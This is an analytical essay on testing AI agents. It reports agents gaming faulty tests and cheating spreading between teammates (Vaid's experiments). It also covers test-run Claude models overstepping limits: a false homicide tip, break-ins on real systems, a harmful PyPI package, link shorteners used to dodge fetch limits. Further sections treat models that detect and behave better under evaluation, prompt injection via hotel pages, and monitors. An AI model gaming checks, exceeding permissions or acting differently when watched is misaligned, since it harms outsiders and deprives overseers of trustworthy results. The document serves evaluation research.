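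Five clean runs are weak evidence of safety, since a task with a 10% chance of harm per run will pass all five 59% of the time. The search also had up to ten tries per starting point, so repetition alone might explain part of the result. In the published counts, eight of the 66 original tasks caused harm within five runs. If all the tasks were equally risky, each run would have roughly a 2.5% chance of harm, and ten runs of an original request would cause harm about 23% of the time. The search found harm much more often than that, so the rewording probably accounts for most of it.

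Correcting for the judge's mistakes narrows the gap but doesn't close it. When people checked a sample of the harms the judge reported, they confirmed 79.5%. Reducing the rate found by the search by a fifth would still leave it at more than twice the 23% expected from repetition. The judge was wrong more often about Claude Opus 4.5 on the operating-system cases that had caused the worst harm with Haiku. With GPT-5 revising the requests, the judge reported harm in 93% of these cases, but people confirmed it in only 57%. A search that stops as soon as the judge reports harm will also include the judge's false alarms in its results.

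Jones and colleagues then gave 117 confirmed requests to other agents, three times each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused harm at least once on 41% of them. A user who makes a request once needs the rate per run, which the published figure doesn't give. That rate could be anywhere from about 14%, if each request that led to harm did so in only one run, to 41%, if each did so in all three.

### What a sample reveals and what needs a search

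An average is more likely to reveal a failure if its trigger is common in ordinary use. If an agent causes harm on one request in 200, a test of 500 typical requests has a 92% chance of including at least one case. If it causes harm on one request in 10,000, the chance is 5%. Many of the ambiguous situations in *Just Do It!?* are probably common, because people often leave out an email address or forget that a folder contains two scripts. A large enough sample of real requests should reveal failures in these situations, if the judge recognizes them. Contradictory requests about file security are probably much rarer, so a tester may have to write them deliberately.

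The harmful wordings that Jones and colleagues found are harder to find by sampling. They saw no harm in five ordinary runs of each task they kept, and in most of their successful cases they had to revise the starting wording further. A bigger sample of ordinary hotel pages may not help find failures caused by hidden instructions, because the page containing them may not exist until an attacker writes it. The same applies to an attack that gets a user to approve a harmful series of small steps. To find these failures, someone has to act as the attacker and test the whole system over several steps.

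Searching for individual failures is the weaker way to test the calendar agent that favours staff in the US. A red teamer can easily find one employee in Singapore with a meeting at midnight, but when a team is spread around the world, someone has to get the bad slot. A tester can see the unfairness only by comparing averages by location across many meetings, as Fairlearn does. The same is true of the image generator, since a single picture of a male boss is not evidence of bias.

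Testers can also use a search to decide what to count. Jones and colleagues found that vague requests to clean up files often led agents to delete too much. A developer could measure how many real requests are vague clean-up requests and test a sample of them to estimate how often users lose files. Rerunning the sample after a fix is a reasonable check, because users won't reword their requests to defeat the fix.

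If the developer of the booking agent blocks the sentence that made it leak the passport scan, the agent will pass every later test on the old hotel page, and the attack success rate on saved pages may fall to zero. The thief can write a different sentence, so the developer has to search for new attacks again as well as rerun the saved tests.

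## Offline testing: independent cases, no side effects, no awareness of the test

Rerunning a saved test is useful only if the result means the same thing each time, as it does with a tabular model. In the Fairlearn lending study, a prediction for one applicant didn't affect the next or cause anyone to be denied a loan, so the team could score the applications it had held out for testing in any order and as often as it liked. Nothing in the columns marked a row as a test case either, so the model scored held-out applicants exactly as it would score new ones.

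If future applicants also resemble past ones, these properties let a tester estimate the error rate in use from the error rate on held-out rows. Agents can lack all three. They copy each other's work, they sometimes act on real websites during a test, and they often notice the test.

Predictive policing was an earlier exception. Police record more crime where they patrol more, and those records then train the next version of the model. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but police happened to record 55 offences in one and 45 in the other. If the force divides its patrols 55 to 45, next year's records will show about the same split, and the model will seem to have predicted it. Held-out records can't reveal the mistake, because they come from the same patrols. Scoring the model on them is still harmless, since the damage comes from using the model.

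### Cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents affect one another's failures. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments (designs and analyses were fixed in advance) on 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Each programming problem had one visible test that was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

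When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A later experiment varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, and the effect differed between models. Going from none to one raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

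Catching cheats only partly solved the problem. An AI reviewer approved just 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running gpt-5.6-luna. Each network had one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. The other 191 agents could see six neighbours' code from the previous round, but not whether it had passed. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Copying may not explain all of the cheating, because some agents cheated before any neighbour had. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none did with an empty record.

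The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a trick that spread in a similar way among agents writing mathematical proofs. One agent found it could redefine the symbols in a theorem, which made an unproven conjecture trivially true without changing its text. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the trick while looking for good techniques. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

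Agents that cheat together may also have been inclined to cheat beforehand. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that found exploits on a message board. The foundation thinks they probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments are better evidence of influence, because in most of them Vaid decided which agents saw a cheat. Under either explanation, failures come in clusters, which makes the failure rate harder to estimate.

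### What clustering does to a confidence interval

If a tester sees a failure rate $p$ in $n$ independent cases, the usual 95% confidence interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a loan model that is wrong on 10% of 1,000 rows, this gives 8.1% to 11.9%. Now suppose the cases come in groups of $m$, and any two cases in the same group have a correlation of $\rho$. A correlation of 0 means that they are independent, and 1 means that they always fail or succeed together. The variance then grows by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

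$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

In Vaid's networks without warnings from honest agents, 30% of 764 agents were cheating by the last round. With 191 live agents per network, those 764 must have come from four networks. The table applies the formula to this result, using invented correlations:

| Correlation within a network | Equivalent number of independent agents | 95% interval around 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 764 | ±3 points |
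| 0.01 | 263 | ±6 points |
| 0.05 | 73 | ±11 points |
| 0.2 | 20 | ±20 points |

Even a correlation of 0.05 removes about nine tenths of the apparent sample. Larger networks would barely help. At that correlation, four networks of a million agents each would still leave an interval of about ±10 points, whereas 40 networks of the original size would bring it down to about ±3. (The formula assumes that all pairs in a network are equally alike. In practice, close neighbours are probably more alike than distant agents.)

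Correlation between agents can change a conclusion. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating by the last round, compared with 30% without warnings. That 18-point difference is clearly above zero if the correlation is 0.05, but not if it is 0.2. The paper's charts use Wilson intervals, which treat agents as independent, so the intervals for the networks are probably too narrow. Vaid's pooled analysis of other comparisons does account for agents that share a problem or an experiment.

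Problems are another kind of cluster. In the network experiment, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second of two problems. Treating these agents as independent cases would suggest a cheating rate below about 0.1%, but the rate was 30% on the first problem. The experiment therefore gives only two observations for predicting what would happen on a third problem. The headline total of 20,111 agents also counts each agent again in every round, so the 9,167 agents in this experiment, almost half the total, were about 2,292 agents over four rounds.

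The same model cheated in 4% or 94% of cases depending on what its teammates had done, so a rate measured on single agents doesn't describe a team, even with a wider interval or more runs. Vaid recommends letting agents see other agents' graded work during evaluations. A tester would also have to report how many teammates there are and what they can see, since the result depends on both.

### Tests that reach real people

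On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder during an automated test. Anthropic had set the model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, one of which had a police tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

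The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to police. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic notified them in October, more than eleven weeks later. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

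Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the incidents into four kinds. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to evade limits on a tool for fetching webpages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says that in most cases the model worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task. This resembles the blind pursuit of goals that Shayegani and colleagues found when no attacker was involved.

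The company describes the real-world impact as minimal. That seems fair for the cases it had found, but the tip was harmless partly because of the website's spam filter, which was not part of the test's design.

Other tests did more damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model's actions went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations.

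In four further incidents, the models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up left the connection open, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic found three of these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search had missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January 2026, came to light only in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. A lender testing a tabular model offline doesn't need such searches, because the test has no side effects.

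### Realism against containment

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the agents had internet access because they were meant to have the tools a real attacker would have. Without those tools, an agent might look less dangerous than it is. After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests. By October, it could resume most of the paused evaluations.

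Rare failures are especially hard to find safely in live tests. If an agent causes real harm in one run out of 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it, and those runs will cause harm three times on average. A lender can find an equally rare error in its model by testing it on old records, without hurting anyone.

A tester can instead block harmful actions as the agent attempts them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it stops the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This protects outsiders, but nobody sees how the stopped runs would have ended. If 3 of 100 runs fail and the classifier stops another 10, the failure rate without it could be anywhere from 3% to 13%.

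An imitation website is the safest choice and the most repeatable, because the tester can reset it after every run, but the agent's behaviour may depend on details that the imitation gets wrong. An imitation police site that accepts every form without a reply would have shown that Haiku submits false tips, but not what it does when an officer writes back with questions.

Containment doesn't protect the test itself. A loan model can't edit the column of correct answers, but a coding agent may be able to change the tests that grade it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model can appear to have solved a hard task when it has only exploited the test environment. Such side effects can inflate its score even if nothing outside the test changes.

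### Models that notice the test

Software could detect tests long before agents existed. In 2015, US regulators accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and switched on the full pollution controls only then. The wrapped classifier in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* did something similar with tabular data, giving harmless predictions when a row looked like an explainer's query. People programmed the deception in both cases, but current language models can pick up signs of a test without anyone having written a rule for it.

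A model may suspect that it is being tested, which testers call evaluation awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as people intend, in 96% of cases. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose from almost none to near US levels in a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro as two models that could tell they were being tested.

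The 96% doesn't mean that the results were wrong in 96% of cases. A model can consider the possibility of a test, dismiss it, and carry on as before. The test misleads only if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test and also suspects one more often in tests than in real use. Let $s$ be the share of cases in which it suspects a test, $f_1$ its failure rate in those cases and $f_0$ its failure rate in the others. The overall failure rate is

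$$F = s f_1 + (1-s) f_0$$

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a tentative post on the forum LessWrong, gives a rough idea of how far apart $f_1$ and $f_0$ can be. The experimenter used a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut, and added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate dropped from 34% to 7%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%.

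For illustration, suppose $f_1$ is 7% and $f_0$ is 34%. If the model suspects a test in 96% of test runs, its overall failure rate in testing will be 8%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real cases, its failure rate in real use will be 31%, almost four times the measured rate. If it suspects a test equally often in both settings, the 8% will also hold in real use. So a tester also needs to know how often the model suspects a test when there isn't one.

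More test runs of the same kind won't solve this. Only about 40 of 1,000 runs would show no suspicion, and an estimate of $f_0$ from 40 runs has an interval of about ±15 points. The model may also have suspected a test in some of those 40 without writing it down. Peralice's 34% has the same weakness, because Fable 5.2 may already have suspected a test in some runs without the added line. The line may also have worked partly as a reminder to behave well.

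### Mistaking the real internet for a test

A model can also mistake the real world for a test, as happened in some of the incidents with accidental internet access. In the worst one, Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, the Python package index, and 15 systems installed it. The model's reasoning repeatedly described everything as a simulation, and Anthropic at first concluded that the model believed this.

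Anthropic's later analysis casts doubt on that. The company restarted the run from various points and edited the evidence the model saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions didn't meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same tool results without the earlier context, were much more likely to conclude that the results came from real systems. Anthropic therefore thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue.

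Anthropic also recreated the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took such actions in roughly 30%. The newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. The test therefore can't distinguish models that would also harm real systems from models that attack only what they correctly believe is simulated, and Anthropic is cautious about applying the 30% figure to the real world.

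### What testers do about awareness

Testers sometimes withhold results because the model recognized the test. The system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in a passage that Simon Willison quotes, omits full results from a set of extreme scenarios, including an attempted murder. The model had often said that it recognized them as tests, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real emergency. Withholding the results is honest, but it leaves that question unanswered.

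AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises developers to give test environments realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal the test to the model. But the easiest way to get realistic responses is to use live systems, which brings back the side effects.

A tester can also change the clues and compare the results, as peralice did with one line and Anthropic did with edited transcripts. If behaviour stays the same when the test becomes obvious, awareness is less of a worry. If it changes, the original score is suspect. The tester still doesn't know what the score would be without any clues, because a model may notice some that no person thought to remove.

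Asking a model whether it thinks it is in a test suggests to it that it might be, as *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out. Reading the model's reasoning avoids this problem, and *Evaluation Awareness*, an IAPS policy brief, recommends keeping that reasoning readable. But models may leave their suspicion out of it. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that evaluators need access to a model's internals as well as its outputs. Evaluators could then use probes to look for signs of suspicion that the text omits.

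Observing real use is the most direct check. Volkswagen's trick came to light after researchers measured exhaust on the road and got far higher figures than in the laboratory. OpenAI similarly supplements its fixed tests with monitoring of training and internal use, and with AI agents that search for misbehaviour. But a failure in real use can do damage, and monitoring only helps if the monitor detects it. When Anthropic tried its newer monitors on the earlier incidents, those that block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. Some of those that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI incident, because they too treated the claim that everything was a simulation as true.

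## Intended use and the boundary of the system under test

Testers can compare a test with real use only if they know what the system is for and which parts belong to it. Both were easy to state for the loan model, which approved or rejected applications and consisted of one model with a threshold. Fairness researchers turned such statements into standard documents in 2018, and by 2019 some were warning against testing a model apart from its surroundings. That warning is more urgent for agents, because the same language model can be harmless or dangerous depending on what a developer connects it to.

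### Model cards and FactSheets

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a page or two, called a model card, with every model they release. The card reports error rates by group. It also states the model's intended use, including the tasks and users the developers had in mind and the uses that are out of scope. The out-of-scope list imitates warning labels on food and toys.

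"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes an example card for a classifier that scores how toxic an online comment is. The card lists helping human moderators as an intended use and puts fully automated moderation out of scope. The classifier would give a comment the same score in both cases, but only a human moderator would read the comment before it is removed. The card therefore already sets a condition on the system around the model.

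The template's designers acknowledge that developers can define the intended use as broadly as they like, and that a card's reliability depends on the person who writes it. Model cards became common anyway, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyses 32,000 of them.

IBM researchers, some of whom also built AI Fairness 360, had made a similar proposal two months earlier in *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018). The service a customer uses may chain several models together. The researchers wanted suppliers to document the whole service, because safe components can make an unsafe system and unsafe components can sometimes make a safe one. In a FactSheet, the supplier states the service's intended use, the settings in which it was tested, and whether a person checks the output or it goes straight to "another tool or actuator".

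One invented example is a fingerprint service that unlocks doors at call centres. It rejects 6% of the right fingerprints at a setting that accepts 1% of wrong ones, and 12.4% at a setting that accepts no wrong ones in the test. The better setting depends on what the door protects, so a call centre might prefer the first and a bank the second.

### The traps of 2019

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that fairness is a property of a court or an employer's hiring process, and that a model on its own can't have it. They describe five traps for researchers who overlook this:

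- **Framing:** testing too small a part of the system.
- **Portability:** moving a tool made for one setting to another.
- **Formalism:** assuming that a formula captures everything people mean by fairness.
- **Ripple effect:** ignoring how people change their behaviour once the tool arrives.
- **Solutionism:** never asking whether the problem needs a technical tool at all.

Selbst and colleagues illustrate the framing trap with a tool that advises judges on whom to release before trial. Suppose it recommends detention for 30 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups. If the judge overrules half of these recommendations in group A but only a tenth in group B, the court detains 15 people in A and 27 in B. The court's decisions then lack demographic parity even though the tool's recommendations have it. Selbst and colleagues recommend drawing the boundary around at least one technical and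 one social element, such as the tool and the judge, though they accept that nobody can include everything.

The portability trap arises because programmers value code they can reuse. The same kind of classifier can predict reoffending, loan default or poor performance at work, but what counts as fair differs between these settings, and sometimes between one court and another. In an example from the paper's discussion of formalism, an employer wastes some time on an interview if a résumé screen wrongly passes an applicant, whereas a defendant may stay in jail if a criminal risk tool wrongly flags them. A fairness measure chosen for one tool may therefore be wrong for the other.

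The framing and portability traps apply to agents with little change. A user who approves an agent's payments is in the judge's position, and a test that leaves the user out can't measure how many bad payments go through.

### From model cards to system cards

The intended-use line is hard to fill in for a general-purpose language model. A developer could satisfy the template by writing "helping people with text", but nobody could tell from that which errors to measure or which uses to rule out. Anthis and colleagues made the related argument that no one can certify such a model as fair for every use.

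Large AI companies now publish system cards. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that these cover catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites for its user, also covers fairness, false statements and attempts to get around its safeguards. System cards therefore extend the content of model cards, keeping fairness and adding risks that had no separate heading in the 2018 template. The similar name doesn't establish whether system cards descend from model cards.

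The word "system" can also mislead. Staufer and colleagues looked at 30 widely used agents and found only four with a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. One passage of their paper counts two. Most other chat agents rely on documentation of the underlying model, which is another instance of the framing trap.

### One model, two sets of permissions

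Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, treat trustworthiness as a property of the deployed system, which includes the model, its instructions, tools, guardrails and human oversight. An agent may also keep a memory between tasks. Two versions of the booking agent show why its documentation should cover all of these parts:

| | Search-only version | Version that can pay |
|---|---|---|
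| Model | Same | Same |
| Instructions | Choose a trip for at most €300 | Same |
| Tools | Flight search, browser, calendar | The same, plus a payment form |
| Permissions | Read only | Charge the user's card |
| Memory | Past trips | Past trips and card details |
| Oversight | The user books the trip | The user gets a receipt |

Suppose both versions pick the wrong date on 2% of 10,000 trips and write exactly the same messages. A tester who reads only the messages will report a 2% failure rate for both. The money lost on wrong bookings is

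$$\text{loss} = N \cdot e \cdot (1-c) \cdot L$$

where $N$ is the number of trips, $e$ the error rate, $c$ the share of errors that someone catches before payment, and $L$ the cost of each wrong trip. If users of the search-only version catch 90% of the errors before booking, 20 wrong trips remain, which cost €6,000 at €300 each. The paying version catches none, so 200 wrong trips cost €60,000. The model and its text are unchanged, but the loss is ten times as large.

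The worst case changes even more. Hidden instructions on a hotel page can't make the search-only version spend anything, but they could make the version with a payment card spend up to the card's limit. Qi and colleagues therefore count confirmation before payments, outgoing messages and changes to protected records as part of safety.

Read-only access can also cause harm. Staufer and colleagues cite an attack on Perplexity's Comet browser that used web addresses to extract data from connected services. An agent that can only fetch pages can still leak a passport number by putting it in the address it requests, so the documentation should also state where the agent may send requests. The tester should also rerun the 2% test after adding the payment form, because the form's description becomes part of the model's input and may change its output.

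### What developers disclose

Staufer and colleagues collected public information on the 30 agents up to 31 December 2025. They checked eight safety fields for each agent, such as sandboxing, internal test results and outside testing. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 fields (56%).

| Kind of agent | Agents | Safety fields with no information |
|---|---|---|
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
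| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat agents with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |

Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, and the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information in one. Developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results. Twenty agents had a documented way for users to pause or stop them, and four ran autonomously without one.

A blank field means Staufer and colleagues found no public information, so the developer may still have run tests privately. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The snapshot is also almost a year old. In the first edition, *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) also found plenty of information about what agents can do and little about safety. The two editions used different criteria for including agents, so comparing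 them can't show whether disclosure has improved.

Sometimes no single company could fill in every row of the booking agent's table. HubSpot sells Breeze, a tool businesses use to set up their own agents. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and its customers can't inspect the underlying model, which comes from OpenAI. Breeze asks for approval of actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run without approval. A buyer who reads only OpenAI's documentation won't learn which setting a particular business chose.

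### How much the rest of the system matters

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) measured how an agent's results depend on its set-up. One task had 152 multiple-choice questions about astronomy. The language model alone got 96.7% right. The researchers then put it in an agent with access to a specialist astronomy model that scored only 67.1%. The agent used the specialist in 99.8% of runs and averaged 68.5%, so testing only the language model would have overestimated the agent's score by 28 percentage points.

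In the three other tasks, the specialist model was better than the language model, and the agent had to work out how to run the specialist model. The researchers varied the information in the request, the use of written reasoning, instructions to check the answer, the time limit and the size of the language model. They ran each of the 432 resulting configurations five times per task. The information in the request had the largest effect on the score in all three tasks, ahead of the choice of model.

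The parts of the system also affected each other. With more time, more runs finished, but the average score fell for the small and medium models and rose for the large one. Instructions to check the answer raised the share of runs that checked against reference data only from 19% to 22%, while a tool that scored the answer roughly tripled that share. This is only one behaviour, but it suggests that a payment form that refuses large charges may work better than an instruction not to overspend.

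One run was poor evidence about a configuration. In 42% of configurations, the agent finished in some runs and not in others. Among serious attempts at the task, differences between configurations explained 46.1% of the variation in scores, and the rest came from repeating the same configuration. If $r_1$ is the share for single runs, the share for averages of $k$ runs is

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1+(k-1)\,r_1}$$

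With $r_1 = 0.461$ and five runs, this gives 0.81, which fits the researchers' advice to use about five.

These experiments measured ability and consistency, not harm, and they did not vary permissions or memory. They show that a model's score can predict the agent's score poorly. The case for testing permissions is based on examples like the payment form, where the possible harm changes because of what the tool does.

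### Working out which part was responsible

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, start from a similar problem. Each add-on for an agent can pass its own safety review, yet the combination may break a rule that no single review could have tested. When that happens, each company can blame another. Hu and colleagues want developers to keep provenance, a record from which someone can work out how each part contributed. They define the contribution of a party $p$ as

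$$\kappa(p) = P(\text{harm}) - P(\text{harm without } p\text{'s decisions})$$

Every party that could reasonably have foreseen the harm then bears responsibility in proportion to $\kappa$. Any remainder falls to institutions, such as certification bodies, that could have closed the gap.

Suppose a user loses €450 because the developer set no spending cap and the travel company running the agent switched off confirmation. Either safeguard would have stopped the payment, so $\kappa$ is 1 for both the developer and the company, and they share the responsibility. Now suppose two add-ons each send the user's passport scan to the same stranger. Removing only one would not stop the leak, so $\kappa$ is 0 for both, and the formula wrongly assigns all the responsibility to institutions. It needs a rule for harms with more than one sufficient cause.

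Hu and colleagues also built monitors that read the first part of a run and predict whether it will fail. The monitors did much better than chance on four benchmarks. A warning early enough to stop a payment would be useful, but predicting a failure doesn't establish who caused it. In their example, they reasonably trace a badly chosen search query to the developer of the search add-on, for not specifying its limits, but the monitor didn't measure who was responsible.

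### Reusing results when a part changes

One objection to testing whole systems is that the results may no longer hold once a developer changes any part. Hu and colleagues accept much of this. They want developers to test each new component together with the existing ones, and to cover every combination that could be active at once. With 20 optional tools, there are 190 pairs and over a million sets. They answer complaints about cost by arguing that lack of trust holds agents back more than the expense of keeping records does. That may justify spending more on testing, but it doesn't justify testing a million combinations.

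Some work does carry over. Qi and colleagues designed fixes for one agent's failures, which cut its violations from four of 24 scenarios to one. They then applied the same fixes to 13 systems built on models from seven families, and all 13 improved on a set of 100 scenarios, but they could only know this by testing each system. Wiedmann and colleagues found that priorities can change with the model. Information mattered most for the open models they tested, while the time limit mattered most for Claude Sonnet 5.

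A developer can reduce retesting by checking which results depend on the part that changed. If the bank limits the booking agent's card to €300 in total, that limit holds whichever model the developer uses. How often the agent books the wrong date depends on the model, instructions and tools, so the developer has to measure it again after changing any of them, but can reuse the old test cases. In 2018, Arnold and colleagues similarly proposed that every change to a service should require a new version of its FactSheet, which can include the FactSheets of unchanged components.

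### Agents without fixed limits

All of this assumes that someone can list the agent's tools and permissions. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue against building agents for which no one can do this. Margaret Mitchell is the first author of both this paper and the model cards paper, so the link between the two debates is documented.

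The 2025 paper by Mitchell and colleagues describes five levels of control that a model can have. At the first, a program only displays the model's output. At the second, the model chooses between paths in the program. At the third, it chooses tools and their inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. They reviewed research and products to see how benefits and risks change across these levels. Some benefits grow, since a more autonomous agent needs less guidance. But mistakes can build on one another over many steps, and an attacker who hijacks the agent can do more with it. They conclude that developers should not build agents that can write and run code beyond limits set in advance, because such agents could override human control. They prefer agents that people can still partly control.

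The argument is based on a review, not on measured rates of harm. The scale also tracks control over the program, not permission to affect the world. A booking agent with a payment form is at the fourth level, but it could lose more money than a code-writing agent on a sealed computer with no accounts. The sealed agent is also hard to classify. It writes and runs code, which puts it at the highest level, but the computer limits what that code can do, so it doesn't meet the paper's written definition of full autonomy. The written definition is easier to defend, because treating every agent that writes and runs code as fully autonomous would rule out ordinary coding agents.

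Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, reach the same conclusion, but they define a fully autonomous system as one that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. They also cite opposing arguments that predate Mitchell's 2025 paper. Liu and colleagues (2023) argued for fully autonomous AI, and Riesen (2022) made a moral case for autonomous weapons that reliably obey the laws of war. Adewumi and colleagues object that Riesen doesn't explain whose laws these are or how anyone would check that the weapons obey them.

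Microsoft's red team exploited human approval more consistently than any other weakness, so an approval button is weak evidence of human control unless someone has tested how people use it.

Full autonomy under the written definition would also make the agent's documentation unreliable. Suppose the search-only booking agent can write and run any code, and finds the user's card number in an old email. It could write a program to pay for a room. Its documentation would still list three tools and read-only permissions, and everyone who tested that version would have assumed that the agent couldn't spend money.

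## People, teams and companies: did continuity shape priorities?

Some of the people who wrote Microsoft's software for checking loan models now work on its software for testing agents and limiting what they can do. IBM has a similar overlap. These people may have brought their habits with them, which could explain why Microsoft tested AI systems for hateful or violent text well before it tested what agents do with a payment form. This effect on priorities is much harder to establish than the overlap itself, because customers, security teams and regulators may have pushed for the same priorities.

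### Five careers at Microsoft

In June 2026 Microsoft released ASSERT, which turns a written policy for an agent into tests, runs them and evaluates the traces. Three of the five people below (Bird, Wallach and Sameki) contributed to both Fairlearn and ASSERT.

| Person | Toolkit years | Later work | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Lutz | Fairlearn, Responsible AI dashboard | 2023 measurement framework, PyRIT | Engineer, AI Red Team |
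| Sarah Bird | Fairlearn | Copilot, ASSERT | Chief Product Officer of Responsible AI |
| Hanna Wallach | Fairlearn, measurement theory | 2023 measurement framework, ASSERT | Vice President and Distinguished Scientist |
| Mehrnoosh Sameki | Fairlearn, Error Analysis, dashboard | ASSERT | Principal PM Manager |
| Besmira Nushi | Error Analysis | Eureka, *Just Do It!?* | Responsible AI at Nvidia |

Lutz moved to Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning team in 2017, worked on Fairlearn and was a key engineer on the December 2021 dashboard. The paper on Microsoft's framework for measuring harms in generated text appeared in October 2023. Lutz joined the AI Red Team a month later and still maintains Fairlearn.

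In November 2019, Lutz also led a reading group discussion of the paper by Selbst and colleagues on the five abstraction traps, and suggested making it part of a mandatory pre-release checklist. So at least one developer of PyRIT already knew the argument against testing a model apart from its surroundings. That doesn't show the paper influenced PyRIT, since security testers had their own reasons to attack whole systems.

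Sarah Bird was a founding researcher of FATE, Microsoft's research group on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. She led product development of Fairlearn, and her team later released ASSERT, according to Microsoft's *Sarah Bird*. Masters of Scale's *Sarah Bird* credits her team with both the Responsible AI dashboard and the later safety evaluations.

Wallach links the two research teams. She founded the Sociotechnical Alignment Center in 2022, and Microsoft Research also lists her as a member of FATE. Microsoft Research's *STAC* describes the center as building on measurement theory from the social sciences and working closely with FATE. Despite its name, the center's stated roots are in measurement, linguistics and statistics, not alignment research.

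According to her conference biography, Sameki co-founded Fairlearn, Error Analysis and the Responsible AI Toolbox. She is due to present Microsoft's agent tools on 16 December. The abstract of *From Intent to Enforcement* (Sameki, 2026) pairs ASSERT with the Agent Control Specification, a standard for placing checks on an agent while it runs.

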